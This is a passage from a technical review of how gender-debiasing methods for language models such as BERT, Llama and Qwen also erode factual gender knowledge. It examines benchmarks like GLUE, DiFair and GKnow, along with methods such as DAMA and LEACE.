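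An appendix to the GLUE study gives indirect evidence that the swapped copies were probably added to the original items rather than replacing them. Kaneko and colleagues tested the MNLI-trained models on sentence pairs such as "The driver owns a cabinet" and "The man owns a cabinet". The first sentence neither entails nor contradicts the second, so the right answer is "neutral", and a model that gives another answer has probably made an assumption about the driver's gender. By this measure, bias fell steadily up to $r = 1$. If the swapped copies had replaced the originals, bias would probably have fallen at first and then risen as the models learned the reversed stereotypes.

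That isn't certain, because BERT also has stereotypes from its original training, and mirrored data could keep cancelling those well past the halfway point. If the copies were added to the originals, the training set at $r = 1$ was twice as large as at $r = 0$. With a fixed number of passes through the data, the models would then differ in how long they trained as well as in how balanced their data were.

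### Problems with the figures

The male-word counts are very hard to believe, since it is unlikely that 98% of QNLI's pairs of questions and Wikipedia sentences mention a man. The search probably matched letters inside longer words, such as "he" in "the", "then" and "other", "his" in "this", and "man" in "many". If so, almost any English text of a few sentences would count as containing a male word. This is an inference that only Kaneko and colleagues' search code could confirm.

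An independent count for SST-2 supports the suspicion. *Rissanen Data Analysis* (2021) used lists of about 530 masculine and 530 feminine words and found the feminine words slightly more frequent, at 2.7% against 2.2%. Kaneko and colleagues, however, have 691 SST-2 items with a male word and only 187 with a female word. The word lists differ, but that is very unlikely to explain the gap between a slight female majority and a male majority of almost four to one.

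The same fault would affect the female-word group, though less severely. For example, "there" and "other" contain "her". An appendix to *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists 210 female words, including "ma" and "hen", which also occur in "small" and "when". If Kaneko and colleagues searched with a similar list, many of their female-word items mention no woman. The true loss on items about women could then be larger than the table shows, because the irrelevant items dilute it, or the extra loss could be unrelated to women.

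Text length could also explain a larger loss on items with female words. A longer text is more likely to contain a listed word, especially if the search also matches parts of words. If debiasing makes a model slightly worse at long or complicated texts, the female-word items will show a larger loss even if the model handles "she" as well as before. A researcher could test this by scoring items that contain words from a random list of the same size, or by comparing items of equal length, but Kaneko and colleagues did neither.

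Some of the results also conflict with the item counts. After context debiasing, QNLI rose by 0.25 points over all 5,463 items and fell by 0.06 on the 5,371 with a male word. By the dilution identity, the change on the other 92 items must have been

$$\frac{0.25 \times 5463 + 0.06 \times 5371}{92} \approx 18 \text{ points.}$$

That is about 17 more correct answers out of 92. The same calculation gives gains of only 2.4 points for augmentation and 2.5 for dropout. For an 18-point gain, the original model must have gotten at least 17 of those items wrong, and nothing about context debiasing explains why it would correct so many. A mistake in the counts or the scores seems more likely.

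The problem is more serious for WNLI, where only six items contain an occupational word, so one changed answer moves the score on them by 16.7 points. The reported change after augmentation is −2.71 points, which can't come from a single run. It could be an average over several runs, but if both models had the same number of runs, each would need at least 43. The paper doesn't mention repeated runs, and it reports no random seeds (the numbers that determine the random parts of training) or confidence intervals.

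Without them, it's hard to know how much of the table is noise. In the SST-2 reversal, the gain of 0.22 points on 872 items is about two film reviews, and the loss of 0.15 points on 187 items is about a quarter of one review. If the two models disagree on 10% of items, a reasonable assumption for models trained separately, the standard error on those 187 items is 2.3 points, or 15 times the loss. QQP is much larger and gives better evidence. Augmentation lowered the score by 0.69 points on its 7,415 items with a female word and by only 0.10 on the rest. Under the same assumption, the standard error on the 0.69-point loss is about 0.4, so even that result is borderline by itself.

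Earlier results from Kaneko and Bollegala suggest how much such scores can vary. In 2021 they tried context debiasing on a version of BERT that ignores capital letters, and tested it on five GLUE tasks. SST-2 fell by 0.7 points and STS-B rose by 0.7, whereas in the 2023 table SST-2 rises and STS-B falls slightly. A control in the 2021 paper, labelled "random", raised BERT's score on RTE by 2.6 points, about twice the largest RTE change for any method in the 2023 study, on all items or on items with a female word.

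Kaneko and Bollegala also debiased RoBERTa, a model with nearly the same design as BERT. Its average over the five tasks fell from 80.6 to 68.7 with the version of the method they recommend, and to 66.5 with the random control. Most of the drop therefore probably came from the extra training rather than the removal of gender information. The 2023 study has no comparable control, so extra training could also explain part of its losses on gender-word items.

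Kaneko and colleagues measured bias in the experiment that varied $r$, but they didn't measure how much bias each of the three methods removed. Context debiasing and dropout lowered benchmark performance less than augmentation did on average, but they may also have removed less bias.

The study's best evidence is therefore that its results consistently go in the same direction. The 27 comparisons aren't independent, since the three methods on each task share the same original model. If that model happened to do unusually well on female-word items, all three debiased models would look worse on them. But each of the nine tasks has its own fine-tuning, and the chance that all nine would go the same way by luck is about 1 in 500. Luck is an unlikely explanation, but length or some other difference between the items could plausibly account for the pattern.

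The consistency is also slightly suspicious. On five of the tasks, fewer than 200 items contain a female word, and the sampling error on those items is several times larger than the typical extra loss, so a few comparisons would probably go the other way by chance. Many repeated runs would remove some of this variation, which is another reason the number of runs matters.

Xu, Chen and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that debiasing affects gendered words most. They compared BERT with three debiased versions, using several measures of how the model arranges its representations of words. The debiased models generally differed from the original more on gendered words than on the whole vocabulary or a random set of words of the same size, though not for every measure and model. These differences are in representations, not test scores, so they make a loss concentrated on gendered words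 more plausible but don't show that one occurred.

### Lost ability or lost stereotype

Even a reliable fall in accuracy on gender-word items might not mean that debiasing damaged the model. A model can use a stereotype as a shortcut, and this often works because the test items contain the same regularities as the training text. For example, a classifier that treats "she" as evidence for "nurse" will be right about most nurses. If debiasing removes that shortcut, accuracy will fall because the debiasing worked.

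GLUE does contain such regularities. *Rissanen Data Analysis* measures how useful a set of words is for predicting a dataset's answers by hiding the words and calculating how much more information is needed to specify the answers. On SST-2 and MRPC, hiding masculine words made prediction harder than hiding feminine words did, and no GLUE task showed the reverse. Gender should not affect whether a film review is positive, so a model that uses "he" or "his" as a clue on SST-2 has learned a quirk of the data. Losing that clue would lower the model's score without making it worse at understanding reviews.

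Sorting test items by their words can partly answer this objection on tasks where stereotypes don't help. One such task is CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. Ideas about nurses or engineers are no use for that. Yet CoLA shows the study's largest loss on items with female words, 3.42 points after augmentation, and this loss is unlikely to come from losing a stereotype.

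The loss may also come from ungrammatical training data rather than lost knowledge about gender. A swap that ignores parts of speech can turn "She lost her keys" into "He lost him keys", which is then added to the training data labeled "grammatical". Lu and colleagues guarded against this, but Kaneko and colleagues don't report whether they did. If they didn't, augmentation trained the model on bad grammar in precisely the sentences with female words, and a more careful swap would avoid the loss.

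To tell whether a debiased model has lost a shortcut or an ability, a researcher has to sort the items again by whether the stereotype leads to the right answer. A model that has lost a shortcut should do worse where the stereotype was right and better where it was wrong, while one that has lost an ability should do worse on both. The GLUE scores can't show which happened, because the female-word items include both kinds along with many to which no stereotype is relevant. Tests that select items by their content can show this directly.

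### Splitting by the gender of the person described

A related design gets part of the way there. Zhu, Stureborg and Fain (2023), in *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models*, grouped texts by the person they describe and not by the words they contain. Their dataset, Bias in Bios, consists of short online biographies, each with one of 28 professions and one of two genders. A classifier has to predict the profession from the text. For each profession, they calculated the true positive rate separately for women and men, for example the share of female surgeons whom the classifier identifies as surgeons. They then combined the differences across professions $p$:

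$$\text{GAP} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{28}\sum_{p}\left(\text{TPR}_{\text{men},p} - \text{TPR}_{\text{women},p}\right)^2}.$$

Squaring the differences prevents a gap in favour of men in one profession from cancelling a gap in favour of women in another.

Zhu and colleagues compared four methods. Two are the familiar counterfactual data augmentation and iterative nullspace projection. The third, "decoupled classifiers", trains one classifier for women and another for men. The fourth, "equality of opportunity", requires the classifier to identify each profession equally often for the women and men in it. The table gives averages over five runs in percent, with the gap in percentage points.

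| Method | Accuracy | Gap | Women identified correctly | Men identified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 79.89 | 15.65 | 80.58 | 78.70 |
| Decoupled classifiers | 79.87 | 15.61 | 80.57 | 78.67 |
| Data augmentation | 79.79 | 14.15 | 80.56 | 78.51 |
| Nullspace projection | 78.14 | 12.11 | 78.90 | 76.77 |
| Equality of opportunity | 72.81 | 11.98 | 73.35 | 71.41 |

The methods that narrowed the gap most also lost the most accuracy, but equality of opportunity lost four times as much as nullspace projection while narrowing the gap only slightly more. Unlike the GLUE results, these show no larger loss for women. Nullspace projection lowered the rate by 1.68 points for women and 1.93 for men, and equality of opportunity lowered it by 7.23 and 7.29. The two studies measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Every biography describes someone whose gender is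 on record, so the biography study can compare losses for women and men, but it has no unrelated texts that would show whether the loss is concentrated on gender-related items.

The figures for single professions bear on the stereotype objection. These are for equality of opportunity, before and after debiasing:

| Profession | Women identified correctly | Men identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
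| Dietitian | 76.20 → 58.15 | 56.25 → 64.21 |
| Surgeon | 36.12 → 36.93 | 62.36 → 40.18 |
| Nurse | 80.54 → 69.91 | 70.42 → 69.90 |
| Photographer | 84.25 → 79.92 | 87.33 → 79.42 |

The results for dietitians show the pattern expected when a classifier loses a stereotype. The original classifier apparently treated being a woman as evidence of being a dietitian, which helped it identify female dietitians and hurt it with male ones. After debiasing, the rate of correct identification fell for women and rose for men. For nurses, the rate fell by more than 10 points among women but did not rise among men, although it should have if the classifier had merely stopped associating nursing with women. For photographers, who had only a small gap to begin with, both rates fell.

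In 10 of the 28 professions, one gender's rate rose while the other's fell, and in the other 18 both fell. So a lost stereotype can explain only part of the decline under this method. Some of the rest comes from requiring the classifier to identify women and men equally often, which it can do by getting worse at the group it used to identify more easily. That is almost exactly what happened for surgeons, where the rate for men dropped by 22 points and the rate for women barely changed.

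The gap did not narrow in every profession. The equality of opportunity method widened it from 4 points to 21 for software engineers and from 3 to 25 for psychologists. The gap widened in 39% of professions with every method except nullspace projection, which widened it in 14%. Zhu and colleagues propose that, at minimum, a method should shrink the gap in each profession without worsening results for the gender that the classifier originally identified less often. No method met this standard in more than half of the professions.

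Reducing bias doesn't always lower performance, however. With data augmentation, the rate for female rappers rose from 68.48% to 82.61%, while the rate for male rappers hardly changed. The rates for both women and men rose for dietitians, nurses, paralegals and yoga teachers. Most of these gains are small, but they come from the same method that caused the largest loss on GLUE. The effect of debiasing on performance evidently depends on the method, how a researcher applies it, and the task.

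### Instruction-tuned models

Nobody seems to have repeated the GLUE comparison on instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow written requests. Kaneko, Bollegala and Baldwin (2024) came closest in *The Gaps between Pre-train and Downstream Settings in Bias Evaluation and Debiasing*. They debiased eight LaMini models, which are small models trained on instructions and answers from larger ones, by fine-tuning (with data augmentation or context debiasing) or through the prompt. They tested the models on English exam questions, entailment between sentences, and working out which words refer to the same person or thing.

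Kaneko, Bollegala and Baldwin corrected a weakness of the earlier study by matching the methods on how much bias they removed before comparing the losses in performance. They used fine-tuned models whose bias scores were within 0.005 of the score reached by prompting. With bias matched, fine-tuning reduced performance more than prompting did on all three tasks. It also changed the models' internal states more. On a scale where 1 means the debiased model's final state points in the same direction as the original's, the fine-tuned models averaged between 0.51 and 0.66, and the prompted ones between 0.73 and 0.87.

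But they scored each task only as a whole, although two of the three had recommended in the GLUE study that researchers score gender-related items separately. Dilution could therefore have hidden a loss on those items. The largest of the eight models has 256 million parameters (adjustable weights), far fewer than the chat models people now use.

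## Tests whose right answer depends on gender

Several teams have built tests in which some items establish a person's gender and others leave it open. Debiasing should weaken a model's preference between "he" and "she" only on the open items. In most published results, it weakened the preference on both kinds, while scores on the general benchmarks in the same studies hardly changed.

### Strength of preference and correctness

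DiFair, published by Zakizadeh and colleagues in 2023, is a collection of 984 gender-specific and 1,522 gender-neutral sentences, each with one gendered word blanked out. "Starting in 1958, ___ was an advisory editor of the journal combinatorica" is gender-neutral, while "The lady made ___ Spurs debut in the North London derby" is gender-specific because "lady" shows that the missing word is "her". In 70 of the gender-specific sentences, the clue is biological, such as someone giving birth. Zakizadeh and colleagues replaced names and dates with random ones so that a model couldn't answer by remembering the original text.

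For each sentence, they take the probability of the likeliest male word, $\tau^m$, and of the likeliest female word, $\tau^f$. The gender-specific score (GSS) averages the gap between the two over the specific sentences. The gender-neutral score (GNS) is one minus the average gap over the neutral sentences. The gender invariance score (GIS) is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{GSS} = \frac{1}{984}\sum_{\text{specific}} |\tau^m - \tau^f|, \qquad \text{GNS} = 1 - \frac{1}{1522}\sum_{\text{neutral}} |\tau^m - \tau^f|, \qquad \text{GIS} = \frac{2\cdot\text{GSS}\cdot\text{GNS}}{\text{GSS}+\text{GNS}}.$$

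If a model gives "he" and "she" a probability of 0.4 each in every sentence, every gap is 0, so its GNS is the maximum of 1 and its GSS is 0. The harmonic mean is 2 × 0 × 1 / (0 + 1) = 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. A model that always gave "he" a probability of 1 would have the opposite scores and also a harmonic mean of 0. An annotator set a human standard by choosing the four most likely words for each blank and assigning them probabilities. The annotator's GIS was 93.85 out of 100, and the best model, XLNet-large, scored 70.01.

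The formula ignores which gender the model prefers. A model that confidently chose "his" for the lady's debut would score as well as one that chose "her". A lower GSS therefore means a weaker preference, but not necessarily more wrong answers.

GenHintEval, from *LFTF* (Qin, Ding and colleagues, 2025), tests whether a model prefers the pronoun that matches a gender hint in the prompt. Its 786 prompts combine 262 occupations with three templates containing "his" or "her". For example, "The nurse put down his bag because" should lead to "he". The score is the average of $P(\text{he}) - P(\text{she})$ for male hints and $P(\text{she}) - P(\text{he})$ for female hints, so it runs from −1 to 1. A companion test, GenBiasEval, leaves out the hint and averages the absolute gap between the two pronouns, so its ideal score is 0.

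A score of zero on GenHintEval can mean that a model treats both pronouns as equally likely despite the hint, or that it always picks the same one. Qin and colleagues found the second pattern when they applied four general model-editing methods to Llama 3.2 3B. The score for following hints fell from 0.50 to 0.00, and the bias score rose from 0.26 to between 0.90 and 0.98. After "The nurse smiled because", the original model gave "she" a 53% probability and "he" 2%. After editing, it gave "he" 100%, reversing the stereotype.

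### Results for BERT and its relatives

The table shows Zakizadeh and colleagues' results for debiased models. ADELE trains small added modules on gender-swapped text and leaves the original weights unchanged. Auto-Debias searches for prompts on which a model's predictions for the two genders differ most, then trains the model to make those predictions alike. The last column gives the percentage of specific sentences for which the model's top choice was a gendered word of either gender.

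| Model | Method | Specific (GSS) | Neutral (GNS) | Combined (GIS) | Gendered word chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | None | 58.02 | 63.91 | 60.82 | 79.98 |
| | Augmentation | 34.05 | 86.44 | 48.85 | 71.14 |
| | Dropout | 55.17 | 68.59 | 61.15 | 74.90 |
| | Context debiasing | 59.50 | 60.46 | 59.97 | 76.52 |
| | ADELE | 34.32 | 80.21 | 48.08 | 76.52 |
| | Auto-Debias | 13.91 | 91.80 | 24.16 | 63.01 |
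| BERT-large | None | 64.83 | 58.70 | 61.61 | 82.42 |
| | Augmentation | 44.34 | 84.26 | 58.11 | 76.42 |
| | Dropout | 19.70 | 91.09 | 32.40 | 75.20 |
| | ADELE | 48.22 | 76.82 | 59.25 | 80.59 |
| RoBERTa-base | None | 57.99 | 73.38 | 64.78 | 80.49 |
| | Augmentation | 32.77 | 82.58 | 46.92 | 76.12 |
| | Dropout | 57.27 | 78.90 | 66.37 | 77.44 |
| | Context debiasing | 53.45 | 80.27 | 64.17 | 75.30 |
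| | ADELE | 42.23 | 70.67 | 52.87 | 16.46 |
| ALBERT-large | None | 43.19 | 90.71 | 58.51 | 73.58 |
| | Augmentation | 26.38 | 93.04 | 41.10 | 72.05 |
| | Dropout | 50.98 | 71.43 | 59.50 | 75.51 |
| DistilBERT | None | 30.05 | 93.55 | 45.49 | 58.33 |
| | Context debiasing | 29.58 | 94.53 | 45.06 | 53.46 |

The specific score fell in 13 of the 15 debiased models. Augmentation raised BERT-base's neutral score by 23 points and lowered its specific score by 24. The combined score improved in only three cases, all with dropout. One of those is hardly a success, because ALBERT gained on the specific sentences but became much less neutral on the others.

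Dropout barely affected BERT-base's specific score but cut BERT-large's by 45 points. Zakizadeh and colleagues suggest that randomness in training could explain this. They trained the BERT-base version themselves, on a tenth of Wikipedia, and took the BERT-large version from a Google release, so the amount of training may also matter. The table has only one model for each combination, which isn't enough to separate these two explanations.

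Without any debiasing, DistilBERT looks much fairer than BERT, with a neutral score of 94 against 64. Part of this apparent fairness comes from a weaker ability to fill blanks, as DistilBERT fills fewer of them with a gendered word. When a model gives less probability to gendered words in general, the gap between the male and female words shrinks on every sentence, which raises the neutral score and lowers the specific one. For example, if "he" falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and "she" from 0.2 to 0.1, the gap falls from 0.4 to 0.2, although "he" is still three times as likely. The same is true of DistilRoBERTa.

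General weakness explains less of the loss from debiasing. After augmentation, BERT-base lost 41% of its specific score but chose a gendered word only 11% less often. With Auto-Debias, the figures were 76% and 21%. The clear exception is RoBERTa with ADELE, a broken model that chose a gendered word in only 16% of cases and did worse on both halves of DiFair.

Auto-Debias has the lowest specific score in the table, yet Zakizadeh and colleagues describe it as harmless on GLUE. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) tested the same publicly released model in *Identifying and Mitigating Social Bias Knowledge in Language Models*, which allows a closer comparison. They had GPT-4 write facts about the groups in existing bias datasets and five student annotators check them. The gender facts include that mothers give birth, daughters inherit an X chromosome from each parent, and women tend to live longer.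 The retention score is the percentage of facts on which the debiased model makes the same prediction as the original.

The next table shows those scores alongside the same models' GLUE results. Each GLUE result is the average of eight tasks, excluding the tiny WNLI task, for which one model has no score. MABEL trains on sentence pairs with the genders swapped, and FAST is Chen and colleagues' own method.

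| BERT-base with | GLUE average, eight tasks | Gender facts retained |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 82.11 | 100 (by definition) |
| Nullspace projection | 82.07 | 66.67 |
| FAST | 82.04 | 95.83 |
| Auto-Debias | 82.00 | 58.33 |
| MABEL | 81.59 | 66.67 |

Without WNLI, the GLUE averages differ by about half a point, while fact retention ranges from 58% to 96%. With WNLI included, Auto-Debias scores 1.8 points below BERT (77.42 against 79.24), but nearly all of the gap comes from 11 WNLI questions. StereoSet's language modelling score doesn't reflect the loss either. It rose from 84.17 to 86.28 after Auto-Debias, the method that retained the fewest facts.

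Chen and colleagues also give GLUE scores for augmentation and dropout, but those scores seem to come from failed training runs. Both models score 2.07 on CoLA, compared with 56.78 for BERT, and the two models have identical scores on RTE and on WNLI. On the fact test, augmentation retained 75% and dropout 87.5%.

The retention score measures agreement with the original model, so correcting one of the original's mistakes would count as a loss. The test also seems to be small. Chen and colleagues don't give the number of gender facts, but nearly all the BERT scores are multiples of 1/48, which suggests 48 facts or a small multiple of that. With 48 facts, the standard error on Auto-Debias's score would be about 7 points, which is far too small to explain a loss of 42 points but large enough to make the ranking of the middle methods unreliable.

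The comparison with GLUE is also uneven, because fine-tuning before each GLUE score may repair some of the damage, whereas the fact test uses the debiased model as it is. Dilution is therefore only one possible reason why the loss didn't show up in the GLUE scores.

### Larger models with nearly unchanged general scores

For models that write from left to right, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, use a regression to separate the influence of stereotypes from that of factual gender. They insert occupational words into prompts such as "The ___ laughed because" and record $y = P(\text{he}) - P(\text{she})$ for the next word. Each occupational word already has two human ratings from −1 (female) to 1 (male): $x_s$ for its stereotype and $x_f$ for its factual gender. They then fit

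$$y = a_s x_s + a_f x_f + b.$$

The stereotype coefficient $a_s$ measures how strongly the stereotype affects pronoun choice when factual gender stays the same, and a good debiasing method would bring it close to 0. The factual coefficient $a_f$ measures the effect of a word's definition and should stay high. The constant $b$ is the model's general lean towards "he".

They tested DAMA, their earlier method, which edits the weights of 9 to 12 middle and upper layers to break the link between an occupation and a gendered pronoun. They compared it with a version that uses LEACE to choose what to remove, and with 2DAMA, a further version meant to leave factual gender in place. The table gives one of the two scores they report on ARC, a set of school science questions.

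| Model | Method | Stereotype coefficient | Factual coefficient | ARC | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 0.234 | 0.311 | 70.2 | 21.28 |
| | DAMA | 0.144 | 0.205 | 69.8 | 21.51 |
| | DAMA with LEACE | 0.118 | 0.171 | 68.3 | 23.81 |
| | 2DAMA | 0.128 | 0.187 | 67.5 | 23.66 |
| Llama 2 13B | None | 0.244 | 0.322 | 72.6 | 19.68 |
| | DAMA | 0.099 | 0.160 | 71.6 | 18.94 |
| | DAMA with LEACE | 0.098 | 0.159 | 71.3 | 19.67 |
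| | 2DAMA | 0.119 | 0.206 | 71.2 | 19.90 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 0.262 | 0.333 | 67.1 | not given |
| | DAMA | 0.069 | 0.090 | 64.6 | not given |
| | DAMA with LEACE | 0.084 | 0.157 | 63.0 | not given |
| | 2DAMA | 0.140 | 0.209 | 63.5 | not given |

In Llama 3 8B, DAMA cut the stereotype coefficient by 74% and the factual coefficient by 73%. The model became less sensitive to both stereotypical and factual gender, but its ARC score fell by only 2.5 points. In Llama 2 13B, DAMA halved the factual coefficient while perplexity improved, so someone who judged utility by perplexity would conclude that DAMA had improved the model.

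The effect on Llama 3 is clearer when the constant, which rose from 0.082 to 0.144, is included. For a word that is female by definition and carries no stereotype ($x_f = -1$, $x_s = 0$), the fitted line gives −0.333 + 0.082 = −0.251 before editing, so "she" leads by about 25 percentage points. After DAMA, it gives −0.090 + 0.144 = 0.054, so "he" leads by about 5. These figures come from fitted averages, and real words usually carry some stereotype too, but they suggest that the edited model could choose the wrong pronoun for some words that are female by definition. Limisiewicz and colleagues think they may have edited too many layers in Llama 3.

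The 73% fall in the coefficient can't be compared directly with the 2.5-point fall in accuracy. The coefficient measures how far apart the two pronouns are, and a model can lose much of that distance while still ranking the right pronoun first. The regression is good evidence that DAMA weakened the effect of factual gender, but it doesn't measure how many wrong answers resulted.

Qin and colleagues found a more extreme case. They fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B to balance "he" and "she" after prompts about occupations.

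| Qwen2.5-7B | Before | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Bias without a hint (ideal 0) | 0.28 to 0.35 | 0.01 to 0.02 |
| Following "his" and "her" (ideal 1) | 0.532 | 0.007 |
| MMLU accuracy | 72.4% | 73.0% |

This result is almost perfect on the bias test and MMLU, but on GenHintEval the model's choice of pronoun no longer depended on whether the sentence contained "his" or "her".

The model may still have handled gender correctly in other kinds of sentences. The debiasing and test prompts have nearly the same form. Each describes someone with an occupation doing something and ends with "because". Fine-tuning may have taught the model that the two pronouns are equally likely after prompts of that form. The same doubt applies to DAMA, since Limisiewicz and colleagues edited and tested the model with the same kind of sentence, though with different occupations. DiFair is less open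 to this objection because its sentences come from Wikipedia and Reddit.

### When a bias benchmark records only the gain

GKnow, a benchmark that Veloso and Schütze released in May 2026, puts factual and stereotypical prompts in the same form. "The sister is nice, isn't ___" is factual because a sister is female by definition. "The nurse is nice, isn't ___" is stereotypical because only a stereotype makes "she" the expected answer. The subjects also include pronouns, first names and personality traits, and other templates ask for a gender or a name instead of a pronoun. Veloso and Schütze used 6,992 of the full set's 91,490 prompts.

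Researchers used GKnow to test neuron ablation in Llama 3.1 8B by setting to zero the 50 neurons that contributed most to stereotypical answers about gender. For each prompt, they compared three answers: the expected word, the word for the opposite gender, and a neutral word such as "they" or "person". The percentages add up to 100, so they appear to be shares among those three words.

| | Stereotypical prompts | Factual prompts |
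|---|---|---|
| Expected word | 67.7 → 47.0 | 91.5 → 79.9 |
| Opposite gender | 28.9 → 23.8 | 7.2 → 12.4 |
| Neutral word | 3.4 → 29.2 | 1.3 → 7.8 |

An ordinary bias benchmark contains only prompts like those in the first column. On these prompts, a lower probability for the expected word counts as an improvement, and the ablated model looks much less stereotyped. On the factual prompts, the same change is a loss because the expected word is correct. Llama originally preferred the expected word on every factual prompt. After ablation, it preferred the opposite gender on 5.5% of them and the neutral word on another 4.9%. The opposite-gender answers are errors, but some of the neutral ones may be acceptable.

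The StereoSet results did not reveal the problem. On the 104 gender items that Veloso and Schütze could use, the probability of the stereotype fell from 65.3% to 62.6% and that of the anti-stereotype rose from 26.3% to 27.6%. Neither change was statistically significant, but both were in the direction that counts as less biased. The problem was visible on DiFair even with only 10 neurons disabled. On 49 of its gender-specific sentences, the gap between male and female words fell significantly, from 45.6 to 40.3 points.

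Disabling random neurons changed the GKnow results by no more than 0.02 points, so the loss depends on which 50 neurons are disabled. Changing the ablation method had a larger effect. When Veloso and Schütze set the neurons to their average value instead of zero, the expected word in Llama lost 6.1 points on stereotypical prompts and 3.3 on factual ones. In Olmo 7B, it lost 13.9 points on stereotypical prompts and more than twice as much, 32.5 points, on factual ones.

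They also tried disabling only neurons that ranked highly for stereotypical prompts but not for factual ones. This moved the expected answers by at most 0.3 points and changed none of the model's choices. The neurons that had a real effect on stereotypes also helped with facts.

Some of the damage extends beyond gender to grammar. Veloso and Schütze disabled five neurons in Olmo and examined its ten most likely next words for each prompt that called for a pronoun after a stereotyped subject. Personal pronouns among these words fell from 308 to 130, and base-form verbs rose from 232 to 344. A base-form verb doesn't fit grammatically after a prompt such as "The nurse laughed because". The study didn't include a general benchmark such as MMLU, so it can't show whether one would have detected the damage.

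### Methods designed to keep factual gender

In two of three Llama models, 2DAMA recovers part of the factual gender information that DAMA removes. In Llama 3 8B, DAMA lowered the factual coefficient by 0.243, and 2DAMA restored 0.119 of that, or about half. In Llama 2 13B, 2DAMA restored 0.046 of 0.162, a little over a quarter. In Llama 2 7B, the coefficient was lower with 2DAMA (0.187) than with DAMA alone (0.205).

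2DAMA adds a step that protects factual gender to the LEACE version, so comparing the two isolates the effect of that step. In Llama 3, the step raised the factual coefficient by 0.052 and the stereotype coefficient by 0.056, so most of the recovery came from debiasing less. The result was better in Llama 2 13B, where the factual coefficient rose by 0.047 and the stereotype coefficient by 0.021.

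2DAMA does better on another bias test, WinoBias, which measures whether a model links a pronoun to the right worker more often when the answer fits a stereotype. In Llama 3, this gap in accuracy fell from 36.8 points to 20.3 with DAMA and 18.7 with 2DAMA. By this measure, 2DAMA reduced bias slightly more than DAMA while keeping more factual gender information.

FAST, Chen and colleagues' method, adds a small network to the layer that contributes most to biased predictions. Its training narrows the difference between a biased statement and its counterpart, and penalises other changes in what the model predicts about each group. BERT retained 96% of the gender facts with these penalties and 52% without them, while the stereotype score stayed close to 50 in both cases. This is good evidence that a method can remove much of the measured bias without losing most of the facts, at least in BERT.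 The bias results need some caution because FAST was trained on biased statements from the same datasets used to test it. FAST also did less well on a larger model, Llama 2 7B, where it retained 79% of the facts, although the language modelling score dropped only from 88.8 to 86.9.

LFTF, Qin and colleagues' own method, fine-tunes only the block of layers that most changes the model's internal representation of the occupation prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced the bias scores to about 0.1 and raised the score for following "his" and "her" from 0.53 to 0.67. But accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths, fell from 50.2% to 36.9%, which is about 175 more wrong answers out of 1,319. Qin and colleagues call this a slight decline. MMLU fell by only 1 point. Debiasing can therefore also cause large losses in skills unrelated to the bias, even when the score on a test of gender knowledge improves.

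The improvement may be partly an effect of the scoring. GenHintEval uses raw probabilities, so a model can score higher just by giving "he" and "she" more probability in total. LFTF seems to raise this total. After a prompt about a nurse, Llama 3 8B gave the two pronouns a combined probability of 0.55 before fine-tuning and almost 1.00 afterward.

LFTF did lower the hint scores of two other models, from 0.53 to 0.39 in Llama 3 8B and from 0.74 to 0.66 in Vicuna 7B, while their MMLU scores changed by no more than about 0.1 points. The Vicuna figures are more reliable, because Qin and colleagues' table of original models lists the same scores for Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B to four decimal places, which is probably a copying error.

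They also tried a prompt asking Qwen for unbiased answers. It lowered the bias scores by 42% to 52%, while the hint score rose slightly, from 0.53 to 0.58. The reported MMLU score matches the original model's to four decimal places, so they may have run MMLU without the prompt. DAMA made Qwen more biased, with scores of 0.38 to 0.52, and raised its hint score to 0.79, so the two kinds of gender information again moved together.

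### Languages, genders and model sizes

Almost all of this evidence comes from short English prompts with one missing word. The tests treat gender as female or male, with "they" at most a neutral alternative. These tests don't show whether a debiased model would lose track of someone's gender over a long conversation or give worse advice on a question where sex matters.

The debiased models are also small by current standards; the largest has 13 billion parameters. Qin and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter model but debiased none above 8 billion. Chen and colleagues found that larger models were harder to debias, but three models from different families are too few to establish a trend in how much knowledge they lose.

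Limisiewicz and colleagues also tested beyond English, using ALMA-R, a 13-billion-parameter translation model. German and Czech usually mark gender in the word for an occupation, so a translator has to infer from the rest of an English sentence whether "the doctor" is a man or a woman. WinoMT tests this with sentences in which a pronoun shows the person's gender. In Czech, the original model was 2.1 points better at producing the right form for men than for women, and after DAMA with LEACE the gap was 17.7 points. In German, the gap rose from 3.7 to 10.0 points.

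General translation quality fell much less. For translation from English into Czech, the score on COMET, an automatic quality measure, went from 89.7 to 88.6. A measure based on matching strings of characters fell more, from 53.8 to 50.1. 2DAMA reduced the difference between how well the model handled forms for men and forms for women to 3.3 points in German, but only to 14.6 in Czech. With a setting that protects more factual gender, the Czech difference fell to 7.2 points, while the German one reversed, and the model became 10.1 points better at the forms for women.

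## Why stereotypes and facts about gender are removed together

Debiasing weakens factual gender information along with stereotypes partly because of how a language model represents words. The model represents each word in context as a long list of numbers, and it uses both kinds of gender information to choose between "he" and "she". If the two signals overlap in that list, an edit that removes one also removes part of the other but leaves signals unrelated to gender almost intact. The loss is then concentrated in gender-related tasks, so an average score across many tasks can hide it.

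### The smallest edit that removes a concept

The mechanism is clearest in linear concept erasure, because the loss can be calculated. Let $X$ be a representation with an average of zero, and let $Z$ be a concept, such as a rating of how strongly people associate an occupation with men. LEACE chooses the matrix $P$ that solves

$$\min_P\ E\,\lVert PX - X\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{Cov}(PX, Z) = 0.$$

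Among all linear edits that leave no number in the representation correlated with the concept, it picks the one that changes the representations least on average.

The solution has three steps. The first is whitening, which rescales the data so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two directions at right angles are correlated. The second removes the component along $u$, the direction in which the whitened data vary with the concept. The third undoes the whitening. If $W$ is the whitening matrix and $Z$ is a single number, then

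$$P = W^{-1}\left(I - \frac{uu^\top}{u^\top u}\right)W, \qquad u = W\,\text{Cov}(X, Z).$$

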